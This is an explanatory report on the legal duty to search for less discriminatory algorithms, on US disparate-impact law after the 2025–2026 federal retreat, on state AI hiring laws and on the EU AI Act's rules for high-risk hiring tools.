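### Many models predict equally well

Training the same kind of system twice can produce two different formulas, because training usually involves some random choices, such as which past cases to use. Often the two formulas are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is wrong about one of ten people. There could be ten such models, each wrong about a different person.

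Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a loan, and half of each group would repay. The bank could use either of these models:

| | Current model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60 | 50 |
| Women approved | 40 | 50 |
| Approved, but would default | 20 | 20 |
| Refused, but would repay | 20 | 20 |

The bank makes 100 loans and has 20 defaults with either model. But the current model approves women at 67% of the men's rate, while the alternative approves men and women at the same rate. A claimant who produces the alternative at the third step of the disparate impact test has a strong case, because the bank can no longer explain the gap by its need to avoid defaults.

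Black and colleagues conclude that a less discriminatory algorithm almost always exists, and that firms should have to search for one. Rejected applicants rarely have the data, money or computing power to find one themselves, while the developer is already training and comparing models. Black and colleagues would therefore move part of the burden to the second step, where a firm could not show that its system was necessary without showing that it had made a reasonable search. In a shorter version, *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), they argue that it makes little sense to call a system necessary if the firm could have found an equally accurate one with a smaller gap. Some American courts in the early 1970s expected employers to address alternatives, but no court had considered such a duty for algorithms when Black and colleagues wrote.

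The duty would not require a firm to achieve equal selection rates or search forever, and the firm could weigh the cost of searching against the size of the gap. Searching would not excuse a system built on badly tainted data. Black and colleagues think landlords should give up tenant-screening systems that depend on eviction, criminal and credit records, because discrimination has shaped all three.

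### How much can a search achieve?

Even if a better model exists, a firm may not be able to find or recognise it. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) point out that a claimant can nearly always produce a model that looks better on past data. For example, a rule could approve only the people in a bank's old records who repaid, plus everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and show no gap in approval rates between groups of later applicants, but it would be useless for assessing the next applicant.

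Laufer and colleagues therefore require that people can reasonably expect the alternative to be at least as accurate on new cases and to have a significantly smaller gap. A court would have to judge whether that expectation was reasonable and might, for instance, distrust a claimant's model that was much more complicated than the firm's. Laufer and colleagues also think a court should judge the firm's past conduct using only the data it had before launch, since two models that looked identical then may perform differently in use.

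A firm might reply that equal selection rates are impossible without losing accuracy. Laufer and colleagues prove that this is true only for very accurate systems. They define a system's usefulness, *U*, as the share of good applicants it accepts minus λ times the share of bad applicants it accepts, where λ now reflects how costly a wrong acceptance is. A model with no gap can be at least as useful as the firm's model if the firm's *U* is no higher than:

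*U*\* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*BR*₁ − *BR*₂)

Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the sizes of the two groups, *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the total numbers of good and bad applicants, and *BR*₁ and *BR*₂ are the shares of good applicants in each group. The first group has the higher share.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people, 600 people in the first group and 400 in the second would repay, and λ is 1. *U*\* is then 1 − 1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.8. To see why, start with a perfect system, which accepts 600 and 400. Equalising the acceptance rates takes at least 200 wrong decisions, such as refusing 200 applicants from the first group who would repay. That is 10% of the 2,000 decisions, so a bank whose system is right less than 90% of the time can't claim that the gap is mathematically unavoidable.

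The proof assumes that someone can choose each decision separately, knowing who would repay. It refutes the claim that no alternative could exist, but it doesn't show that someone training a model would find one. The alternative could also be worse on other measures, such as the share of accepted applicants in each group who repay.

The defence that the search would take too long also largely fails if the law ignores trivial improvements. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the very least discriminatory model is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. But they also show that a firm with full information could quickly get discrimination as close to the minimum as it liked.

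They then tried a simple search on real data. They retrained models up to 100 times, kept the one with the smallest gap, and tested it on new cases. On the income data, the gap was 4.5 points smaller than average for one kind of model, 1.7 for a second and 1.0 for a third. The second kind became slightly less useful and the third slightly more. On a small credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

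Black and colleagues' "almost always" is therefore easier to defend as a claim that less discriminatory systems exist than as a claim that they are much less discriminatory. Retraining at random also misses much of the possible reduction. In Dai and colleagues' study, a lucky random choice among models within two points of the best accuracy cut the gap in the credit data by 46%, whereas deliberately reversing decisions removed the whole gap with a smaller loss of accuracy.

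### When can a firm stop?

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) offers a rule for when a firm can stop searching. The rule addresses critics' worry that the duty to search has no end, because the next model might always be better. The firm first decides how much improvement would justify the cost of training one more model. It then trains models one at a time, keeps the one with the smallest gap between groups, and calculates the most it could expect to gain from training another. It stops when that figure falls below its threshold.

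The calculation multiplies two upper limits. The first is the largest possible improvement, which is the whole of the remaining gap. The second is the chance that the next model will beat the best so far. After *t* models, where *t* is more than 1, that chance is at most:

1 − [(*t* − 1)/*α* + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

The limit holds with confidence 1 − *α*, however the firm decides when to stop. Suppose a bank has trained 101 models, the best has a gap of 5 points, and *α* is 0.05. Another model has at most a 7.3% chance of beating it, so the bank can expect one more model to reduce the gap by no more than 0.37 points. If the bank's threshold is 0.1 points and the best gap stays at 5, it must train about 450 models. Training them would have cost less than two cents at the prices in Hays and colleagues' experiments, although commercial models can cost far more.

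In tests on public data about income, employment and mortgages, the real gain from each extra model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than 10. The rule was cautious, typically continuing for tens of models past the ideal stopping point and sometimes longer. Hays and colleagues warn that their datasets were small, and that models trained on a large lender's records would probably vary less.

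A certificate of this kind covers only one way of training. The manufacturer of the health software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied could have retrained its model to predict cost a thousand times and correctly shown that another attempt wouldn't help, when it needed to predict illness instead. A court should therefore ask which targets and inputs a firm considered before asking how many models it trained.

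### Can a claimant prove it without the firm's data?

Unless courts adopt the duty that Black and colleagues propose, the claimant has to show that an alternative exists. Firms often refuse to hand over their models and data, calling them trade secrets. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, propose a way to estimate what the firm could have achieved without building a model as large as the firm's:

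1. The claimant obtains test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the size of the firm's model and of its full training set.
2. The claimant trains at least seven small models with different fairness penalties, and plots each model's prediction error against its gap.
3. A curve through the best of these models shows the lowest error that small models can achieve for each size of gap.
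4. The claimant uses a formula to predict where the curve would lie for a model as large as the firm's. According to the formula, the curve keeps its shape and moves down as models and datasets grow.
5. If the firm's model lies well above the curve, the firm could probably have had a smaller gap with the same error.

Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on 10,000 invented records, varying the size of the models but not the amount of data. The predicted curves fitted well but not perfectly, and several sets of constants fitted about equally well. Those sets could give different predictions for a large model, and a defendant's expert would point this out. For now, the method may be more useful for persuading a judge to order the firm to disclose more, as Cen and colleagues themselves suggest.

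In lending, the selective labels problem is a further obstacle. Liu and colleagues have developed a formal test that accounts for this problem when checking for a less discriminatory alternative. The test assumes that two applicants with the same recorded details are equally likely to repay, even if the bank accepted one and refused the other. That assumption fails if loan officers noticed something they didn't record.

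### Is the search itself discrimination?

A firm that compares models by their effect on each race is taking race into account, and critics argue that this makes the search unlawful. They cite two U.S. Supreme Court decisions. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because nearly everyone who would have been promoted was white. The court held that this discriminated against those who had passed. In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), it struck down admissions policies that gave some applicants an advantage because of their race. Cen and colleagues note that fear of similar lawsuits discourages employers from looking for alternatives.

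Black and colleagues reply that the firefighters in *Ricci* had already taken the exam, some after months of expensive preparation, and that the court accepted that employers may consider race when designing a fair test, before anyone takes it. The Harvard decision concerned the choice between individual applicants. A bank that compares models on past cases makes no decision about anyone based on race, and the model it chooses need not take race as an input. Black and colleagues add that, since several models are equally good, nobody has a legitimate claim to be judged by a particular one.

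The men in the loan example may not accept that last point, since ten more of them would have got loans under the current model. They could object that the bank switched because too many of the people it approved were men. But the bank has no better reason to prefer the current model, which refuses ten more women.

The reply works best for a bank that trains its models without information about race or sex and uses that information only to compare the results. It is weaker for a fairness penalty, which may reward an input only because it is common in one group, and it doesn't justify separate cut-offs at all. A bank that changes its model for future applicants is also in a much better position than one that sees who has passed, dislikes the result and scores the same people again, which is close to what New Haven did.

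## What does American law require now?

A firm that could have found a less discriminatory system faces few consequences unless someone can sue it. In the United States, whether someone can now depends on the claimant and the state. Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate-impact cases since 2025, but they can't repeal the statutes that let private claimants bring them. Several states have passed their own rules on automated decisions. Most of these require companies to tell people about a system, but few require testing.

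### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). In a passage the Justice Department quoted, the order objected that disparate-impact liability creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of unlawful discrimination from differences in outcomes.

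The agencies then abandoned the disparate-impact standard one by one. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. The Education Department stopped applying the standard to schools in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, followed in August. The FTC argued that cases without discriminatory intent exceed its authority and effectively require companies to decide by race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

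The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, rewrote its rule on credit discrimination. The old rule stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* to apply to loans. In the new rule, in force since 21 July 2026, the bureau denies this. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the bureau found no reference to effects in the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits.

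Under the new rule, a bank whose formula disadvantages an ethnic group by relying on postcodes breaks the law only if somebody designed or applied that input intending to help or harm a group. That will be rare and hard to prove, because training usually determines how much weight each input gets. The rule also stops commercial lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special lending programmes for people they would otherwise refuse.

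The EEOC has been withdrawing its written advice to employers. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on criminal records in hiring (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). It is also withdrawing in two stages from the selection guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. The part on how to show that a test is related to the job is now at the White House, while the part on keeping records of how tests affect each group has to go through public comment first.

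Some employers may regret losing the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out that courts have long accepted the guidelines' method for proving that a test is necessary. An employer whose test disadvantages a group will still have to prove that the test is necessary, but will have no officially approved way to do it.

The commission's December vote to end annual workforce reports rests partly on a constitutional argument. In its July proposal, the EEOC (2026) reasoned that the reports force employers to classify workers by race even when nobody has alleged discrimination, and may encourage them to favour minorities. It also thought the reports cost too much, having earlier estimated that employers spend about $273 million a year on them. The chair, Andrea Lucas, told NPR that some companies had used the figures to decide whom to hire and promote.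 The commission can still demand such data when it investigates an employer, but choosing which employers to investigate will be harder.

### Which claims survive?

An agency can stop bringing cases and withdraw its own rules and guidance, but it can't change a statute or overrule a court. The table shows when a private person can still challenge a neutral rule.

| Federal law | What it covers | Can a private person claim disparate impact? |
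|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Work: race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Yes. Congress wrote the test into the statute in 1991. |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Work: people aged 40 and over | Yes for employees, since a 2005 Supreme Court ruling. Courts disagree about job applicants. |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | Work: disability | Yes. The statute covers tests that screen out disabled people. |
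| Fair Housing Act | Housing and mortgages | Yes, since a 2015 Supreme Court ruling. |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All kinds of credit | Unsettled. The Supreme Court has never decided. |
| Title VI | Organisations that receive federal money: race, colour, national origin | No, since a 2001 Supreme Court ruling. |

The agencies' retreat therefore matters most under Title VI, where nobody else can bring the claim. It also matters a good deal for credit, because borrowers no longer have a regulation to rely on. They can still argue that the bureau has misread the act, and since *Loper Bright* (2024) courts don't have to defer to an agency's reading of a statute. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns lenders that they still face claims under state law. On the day the bureau published its rule, New York's financial regulator reminded lenders that a credit decision with a disparate impact may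 be unlawful in that state.

The law itself has changed least in employment. Losing the EEOC as an enforcer still hurts applicants, because the agency can demand an employer's records before anyone sues, while a rejected applicant usually knows only that they were rejected.

### The case that disparate impact is unconstitutional

Lucas asked the Justice Department whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the commission interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the government on the law, replied on 9 June 2026 that they were not. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), is the fullest official statement of the case against disparate-impact liability.

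The constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbids the government to treat people differently by race unless it has a compelling reason and acts as narrowly as possible. It guarantees equal treatment rather than equal results. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that a neutral law doesn't violate it merely by burdening one race more than another. The government also can't evade the ban by pressing private companies to discriminate on its behalf.

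The office argues that disparate-impact liability does put pressure on employers. Nearly every job requirement disadvantages some group, so nearly every employer could face a claim. Suppose 1,000 white and 250 Black applicants take a test, and 400 and 70 pass. The selection rates are 40% and 28%, so the result fails the four-fifths rule. To defend the test under the guidelines, the employer may have to commission a study comparing scores with job performance, and then defend the study in court. The office counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for such a study. Or the employer could quietly pass ten of the Black applicants who failed, which would raise their group's selection rate to 32%, exactly four-fifths of the white rate. Title VII forbids this, but it is much cheaper than a study, and outsiders may never find out.

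*Ricci v. DeStefano* is the office's main example, because New Haven threw out its exam results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in that case that the court would sooner or later have to settle the conflict between disparate impact and equal protection. The court had already warned in *Wards Cove* that employers might resort to quotas if they had to defend every statistical imbalance.

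In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a case about electoral districts, the court ruled that part of the Voting Rights Act creates liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. The office wants to read Title VII in a similar way. Unequal results would then be evidence of hidden intent but would no longer be enough for liability on their own. This reading would make every step of the test stricter.

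| Step | What the statute requires | How the office would apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a gap. | The claimant must give specific facts about the cause from the start of the case. |
| Necessity | The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. | The employer needs only a reasonable link to a valid purpose, and the office presumes that common requirements have one. |
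| Alternative | The claimant shows an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. | The alternative must be just as effective and no more costly. If that is debatable, the employer wins. |

The requirements that the office presumes to be job-related include aptitude tests and high school graduation, the two that Duke Power used. The office argues that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination, given the company's history of segregation and the timing of its tests, and doesn't say that the case was wrong. An employer with a less incriminating history could presumably use the same requirements today.

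On this reading, most automated hiring systems would easily pass the second step, because they are designed to predict something about work. Even a system that predicts supervisors' prejudiced ratings has a plausible link to the job. A claimant would have to rely on the third step and find an equally good system with a smaller gap between groups.

But the office also says that a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. That seems to cover an employer that chooses between two equally accurate models because one has a smaller racial gap. If so, the employer could face one claim for refusing that model and another for adopting it. The office might answer that the refusal counts only as evidence of a bad motive. But it doesn't explain how an employer could safely adopt the kind of alternative Black and colleagues want firms to search for.

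### The reply

Former leaders of the EEOC, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal on 1 July, summarised in Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). They argue that Title VII was never only about motive, because the 1964 text also covers practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They add that the majority in *Ricci* found a way for the two kinds of claim to coexist, and that no other justice joined Scalia's opinion. They also say that a ruling about drawing electoral districts by race shouldn't govern hiring tests.

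Their most practical point concerns the second step. The law doesn't require equal results, and an employer can keep a test with a large gap between groups if the test measures what the job needs. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the right question about a machine that scores CVs is also whether it measures what the job needs. An employer who can show that it does has no need to adjust anyone's result. By presuming the answer, the office would relieve employers of a burden that Congress deliberately put on them in 1991.

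Disparate-impact claims can also reveal discrimination that nobody could prove directly. A manager who wants fewer Black employees could choose an input that is a proxy for race and never tell anyone why. A claimant would struggle to prove intent, but could show that the input excludes Black applicants and doesn't predict performance. The office accepts this use of statistics in principle, but its test would let the employer escape liability by giving any plausible reason, which someone hiding a motive will usually have prepared.

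The former leaders also object that the office offers no evidence that the law has pushed employers to make decisions based on race. *Ricci* shows that this can happen, and Lucas says that some companies paid managers to meet diversity targets. But if the pressure were strong everywhere, it should affect hiring at large employers, which have the most to lose from a lawsuit. In the audit by Kline and colleagues, such employers contacted applicants with white names slightly more often than those with Black names. This result doesn't rule out racial preferences at some companies or later in the hiring process.

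The office is more persuasive about the guidelines than about the statute. An employer that faces dozens of documentation requirements has a reason to look for a shortcut, and simpler requirements would weaken that reason. With an automated system, much of the information for a study may already exist, because the provider needed past cases to train the system. The main difficulties are the quality of those records and the lack of outcomes for people the employer rejected.

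For now, the opinion doesn't bind any court. The law firm Husch Blackwell advises employers to keep showing that their hiring criteria are job-related, because private claimants and state agencies can still sue. The opinion also doesn't cover age claims, since courts apply less constitutional scrutiny to distinctions based on age than to those based on race. An older worker's disparate-impact claim is therefore less vulnerable to this challenge than a Black worker's, although employers have an easier defence against age claims.

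### Colorado's law and xAI v. Weiser

Colorado passed one of the most ambitious state laws on automated decisions but repealed it before it took effect. Epstein Becker Green (2026), another law firm that represents employers, traces the law's history.

Colorado enacted its Artificial Intelligence Act on 17 May 2024. The act covered "consequential decisions", such as whom to hire or dismiss. An employer that used a high-risk system would have had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination, assess the system's effects every year, run a risk management programme, and tell people when it used the system. An employer that had never checked for gaps in outcomes between groups would have struggled to show reasonable care, although the act didn't ban every such gap.

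The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. Legislators meant to rewrite it in a special session in August 2025, but only postponed it to 30 June 2026. A working group convened by the governor, Jared Polis, then drafted a replacement.

On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the act. It argued that a duty to avoid "differential treatment or impact" would compel speech by making developers build the state's views into their systems. It also claimed that the act violates equal protection and the constitutional limits on state interference with trade. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law.

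On 24 April, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked the court to suspend the case because the legislature might change the law. Three days later the judge agreed and put enforcement on hold. The court didn't rule on any of the constitutional arguments, so other states can learn little from the case about whether they may impose a similar duty.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and drops the risk management programmes and annual assessments, leaving mainly duties to notify people and disclose information. The state published draft rules in August and took comments until 26 October. xAI has 28 days from the final rules to amend its complaint and ask the court to block the new law as well. Its original argument looks weaker against a duty to notify people, which doesn't require a developer to change what a system decides.

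### The other states

California has two sets of rules that apply to automated employment decisions. Since 1 October 2025, its employment discrimination rules have expressly covered systems that make or "facilitate" decisions about jobs. Investigators and courts may consider whether an employer tested its system, though the rules don't require testing. From 1 January 2027, separate privacy rules will require businesses to give notice before they use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring and pay. People will be able to ask how the technology was used and, in some cases, opt out.

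California's legislature has also tried to stop employers from leaving dismissals to software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses Act" in October 2025, calling its restrictions too broad. Legislators passed a revised bill, SB 947, at the end of August 2026, and gave him until 30 September to sign or veto it. The bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone, require a person to verify the grounds independently, and let workers sue. It wouldn't apply when employers reject job applicants.

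Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring and firing. An employer that doesn't can break the law even if its system treats everyone fairly. The law also forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. In May the state proposed detailed rules on what the notice must contain, but it withdrew them on 2 June, so employers don't know exactly how much they must say.

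Connecticut's law, signed on 27 May 2026, takes effect in stages. Since October 2026 employers announcing mass layoffs have had to disclose whether AI or other technology contributed to them. From October 2027 employers using an automated product must tell applicants and workers which product it is, what it is for, and which personal data it analyses. An employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, but a court may consider the employer's efforts to test for bias.

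New Jersey has moved against the federal trend. In December 2025 its Division on Civil Rights adopted rules that set out how disparate-impact claims work under state law, including claims about automated hiring tools.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use AI with the intent to discriminate. A disparate impact alone doesn't violate the act, but employers in Texas can still face federal claims under Title VII.

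| Law | In force | Does it require a bias test? | Does it require notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII | Now | No, but evidence that a system is job-related is a defence | No |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Never | Yes, through annual assessments | Yes |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 | No | Yes |
| California, employment rules | Now | No, but testing can help an employer and its absence can count against one | No |
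| California, privacy rules | January 2027 | No, though some businesses must assess risks | Yes |
| Illinois | Now | No | Yes |
| Connecticut | Partly now, fully in October 2027 | No, but a court may give credit for testing | Yes |
| New Jersey | Now | No | No |
| Texas | Now | No | No, for private employers |

New York City is an exception, since it requires annual bias audits of some hiring tools.

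The earlier example shows how these laws differ. A model rejects everyone who has been out of work for two years, and so approves 95% of men and 70% of women. In Texas the employer hasn't broken the AI act unless it meant to exclude women. In California or New Jersey a rejected woman can challenge the rule without proving intent, and in California the employer's failure to test the model may count against it. In Illinois the employer must also have told her that it was using AI. The notice gives her a reason to ask questions, but she won't learn from it that women did worse than men.

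Testing also carries a risk for the company, because finding a gap may help a claimant. The *National Law Review* therefore advises employers to have lawyers direct their analyses, so they can try to keep the results confidential. In May 2026, a federal judge in *Mobley v. Workday* accepted that this may protect some bias tests, though not the underlying facts about how a tool performs. But an employer that wants credit for a test will presumably have to reveal the results.

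### Can Washington override the states?

The president can't cancel a state statute by executive order, but he can direct federal agencies to challenge it. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which called for lawsuits against state AI laws that the administration considers burdensome, and for limits on federal funding. The attorney general set up a task force to bring the lawsuits in January 2026. According to Epstein Becker Green, the task force had not sued any state by September, although the Justice Department had joined xAI's case.

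Congress could override, or preempt, state laws. In March the White House asked it to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would stop states from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models for three years. States could still regulate how employers and others use the models, so the hiring laws in California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois would probably survive. But states might lose the power to tell providers how to train their models, even though much of the discrimination begins with the choice of targets and training data.

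## What do European law and international standards require?

The European Union regulates AI hiring tools through its equality laws and its AI Act. The equality laws already apply, and they forbid employers to discriminate whether a person or a computer makes the decision. The AI Act regulates the tool as a product, much as older laws regulate toys and medical devices, and lists what the company must check before selling it. Most of the Act's duties on hiring tools start only in December 2027. Neither the equality laws nor the AI Act sets a numerical limit on the gap between groups.

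### Equality law applies already

The main prohibitions on discrimination are in directives, which member states must turn into national law. The directive on racial and ethnic origin covers work, housing and services. Another covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. Two more cover sex discrimination, one at work and the other in the sale of goods and services. A landlord whose software turns away older tenants therefore breaks none of these directives, but may break national law.

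*It's complicated* (Meding, 2025) points out that direct discrimination in EU law requires no intent, so a claimant doesn't have to show that a machine had a motive. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer list of protected characteristics, but it mainly binds public bodies, and lawyers disagree about how far it binds private companies.

Equality law can apply to quite complicated systems. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found, under existing equality law and without the AI Act, that Facebook's system for distributing job adverts discriminated against women. *Analysing the EU Ai Act's Treatment of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Kgomosotho, 2025) reports that women made up 85–97% of the users who saw adverts for secretaries, and men made up 96% of those who saw adverts for mechanics. The institute's findings aren't binding, but a court could apply the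 same law.

### One hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a software company sells a tool that scores CVs, and a supermarket chain buys it to choose whom to interview. Under the EU AI Act, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. The act classes recruitment tools as high-risk, along with systems for credit scoring, welfare and policing. A provider can avoid the label if its tool poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow clerical task. But this exception never covers a system that profiles people, such as one that scores applicants.

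Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current duties. Article 9 requires the provider to identify the risks that its tool poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and keep reviewing them for as long as the tool is in use. These rights include freedom from discrimination, so the provider must consider whether the tool will disadvantage women or ethnic minorities. Any remaining risk must be "acceptable", and the provider makes the initial judgment of whether it is.

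The provider must also test the tool before selling it, using measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The act requires only that these be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so one provider might require women's selection rate to be at least 90% of men's, another might require only 70%, and a third might compare only error rates.

Deman describes a possible loophole. The provider must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, such as an employer using the hiring tool to choose whom to dismiss. But the requirement to reduce risks refers only to those from the intended use. This may be a drafting mistake, since a later paragraph of the article calls for reducing all the risks the provider has evaluated.

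Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to examine its training and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures to prevent or reduce them. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. A provider in Amazon's position would have to check the past CVs in its training data for such biases before selling its tool.

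The provider must also consider what it assumes the data measure. If it uses supervisors' ratings to represent good work, it should notice at this point that the ratings may reflect prejudice. But Article 10 doesn't forbid a poor choice of target, and the act doesn't define "bias".

Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can oversee it. The chain's recruiters must be able to understand its limits, override its scores and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. This is a lot to expect, because people in experiments readily followed discriminatory advice.

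Under Article 15, the tool must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and the provider must state that level in the instructions. The article doesn't require equal accuracy for every group. The instructions must describe how well the tool performs for particular groups only "when appropriate". If the tool keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must also limit feedback loops.

Article 26 requires the supermarket chain to follow the tool's instructions, assign oversight to competent staff with the authority to intervene, and tell applicants and workers that it uses the tool. The chain must also monitor the tool, and if it has reason to think that the tool endangers people's rights, it must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. But the article does not expressly require the chain to count how many men and women the tool selects. The chain also has to keep the tool's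 automatic records for only six months, which is too short to find out how most new employees turn out.

The chain doesn't have to assess the tool's effects on fundamental rights before using it, because Article 27 exempts ordinary private employers. A public hospital that bought the same tool would have to assess those effects and describe who might be harmed, how staff will oversee the tool, and what the hospital will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty, as do organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance.

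To save money, the chain might ask a general-purpose chatbot to rank the CVs. The chain could then become a provider itself, because Article 25 places a provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. Few personnel departments could easily do the testing that Article 9 requires. The chatbot's maker wouldn't have to help if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

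### Who checks the work?

| Task | Who does it | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Manage risks and test the tool (Article 9) | Provider | Authorities, on request |
| Examine the data for bias (Article 10) | Provider | Authorities, on request |
| Make oversight possible (Article 14) | Provider | Deployer, in the instructions |
| Measure accuracy (Article 15) | Provider | Deployer, in the instructions |
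| Oversee and monitor the tool (Article 26) | Deployer | Provider and authorities, if the deployer finds a serious problem |
| Assess effects on fundamental rights (Article 27) | Public bodies and some private deployers | Authorities, who must receive the results |

No outside body has to examine a hiring tool before it goes on sale. The provider assesses its own work, declares that the tool complies, and attaches the CE mark familiar from toys and kettles. It must keep the documents for ten years in case the national authority asks for them. If the authority finds a breach of these duties, it can impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (The cap for small companies is the lower of the two.)

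Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but it lets the company with the most to lose from a bad result decide how to look for one. Some biometric systems need an independent assessment, and the European Commission can extend that requirement to hiring tools.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. They will now apply to systems for hiring, credit, welfare and similar decisions from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

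The legislators said they delayed the duties mainly because the technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. Under the original schedule, companies would have had to pay for compliance work before anyone could tell them what it required. The delay leaves job applicants less protected, because providers can sell hiring tools for another 16 months without examining them as the act requires.

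The wait may be much longer for some tools. If a provider has sold even one copy of a tool before the deadline, it can keep selling that tool afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A provider might therefore have reason to launch in November 2027 and then leave the design unchanged. This will be harder for products built on language models, which providers update often, but there may be disputes about whether putting a new language model in an old product is a significant change.

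### Using sensitive data to find bias

European privacy law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation, which auditors need in order to compare groups. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems, but doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

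The use must be strictly necessary. For the newly included organisations, the suspected bias must also be likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone has to meet six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
2. The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects it with up-to-date security, including replacing names with codes.
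3. Only authorised people can see the data, under a duty of confidentiality, and the organisation documents their access.
4. The organisation does not pass the data to anyone else or let others see it.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. It records why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The objection is that this lets more organisations hold information that could do great harm if leaked or misused. A Dutch parent might reasonably hesitate to tell a benefits agency their ethnic origin so that it can check its fraud model for bias. Deman warns that organisations could use bias correction as a cover for collecting sensitive data. The EU's two data protection bodies raised related concerns in a joint opinion of 20 January 2026. According to National Law Review, they wanted the permission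 to be clearly limited and subject to strong safeguards. According to Mondaq, they also wanted it reserved for cases where the risk from bias was serious enough.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU argue that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. They add that bias can also come from a deployer's actions, or from systems outside the high-risk category, such as some that assess permit applications. Their argument that data are needed is persuasive, since a system can disadvantage an ethnic group even without data on ethnicity. The final text also keeps the strict necessity test, but leaves organisations to apply it themselves.

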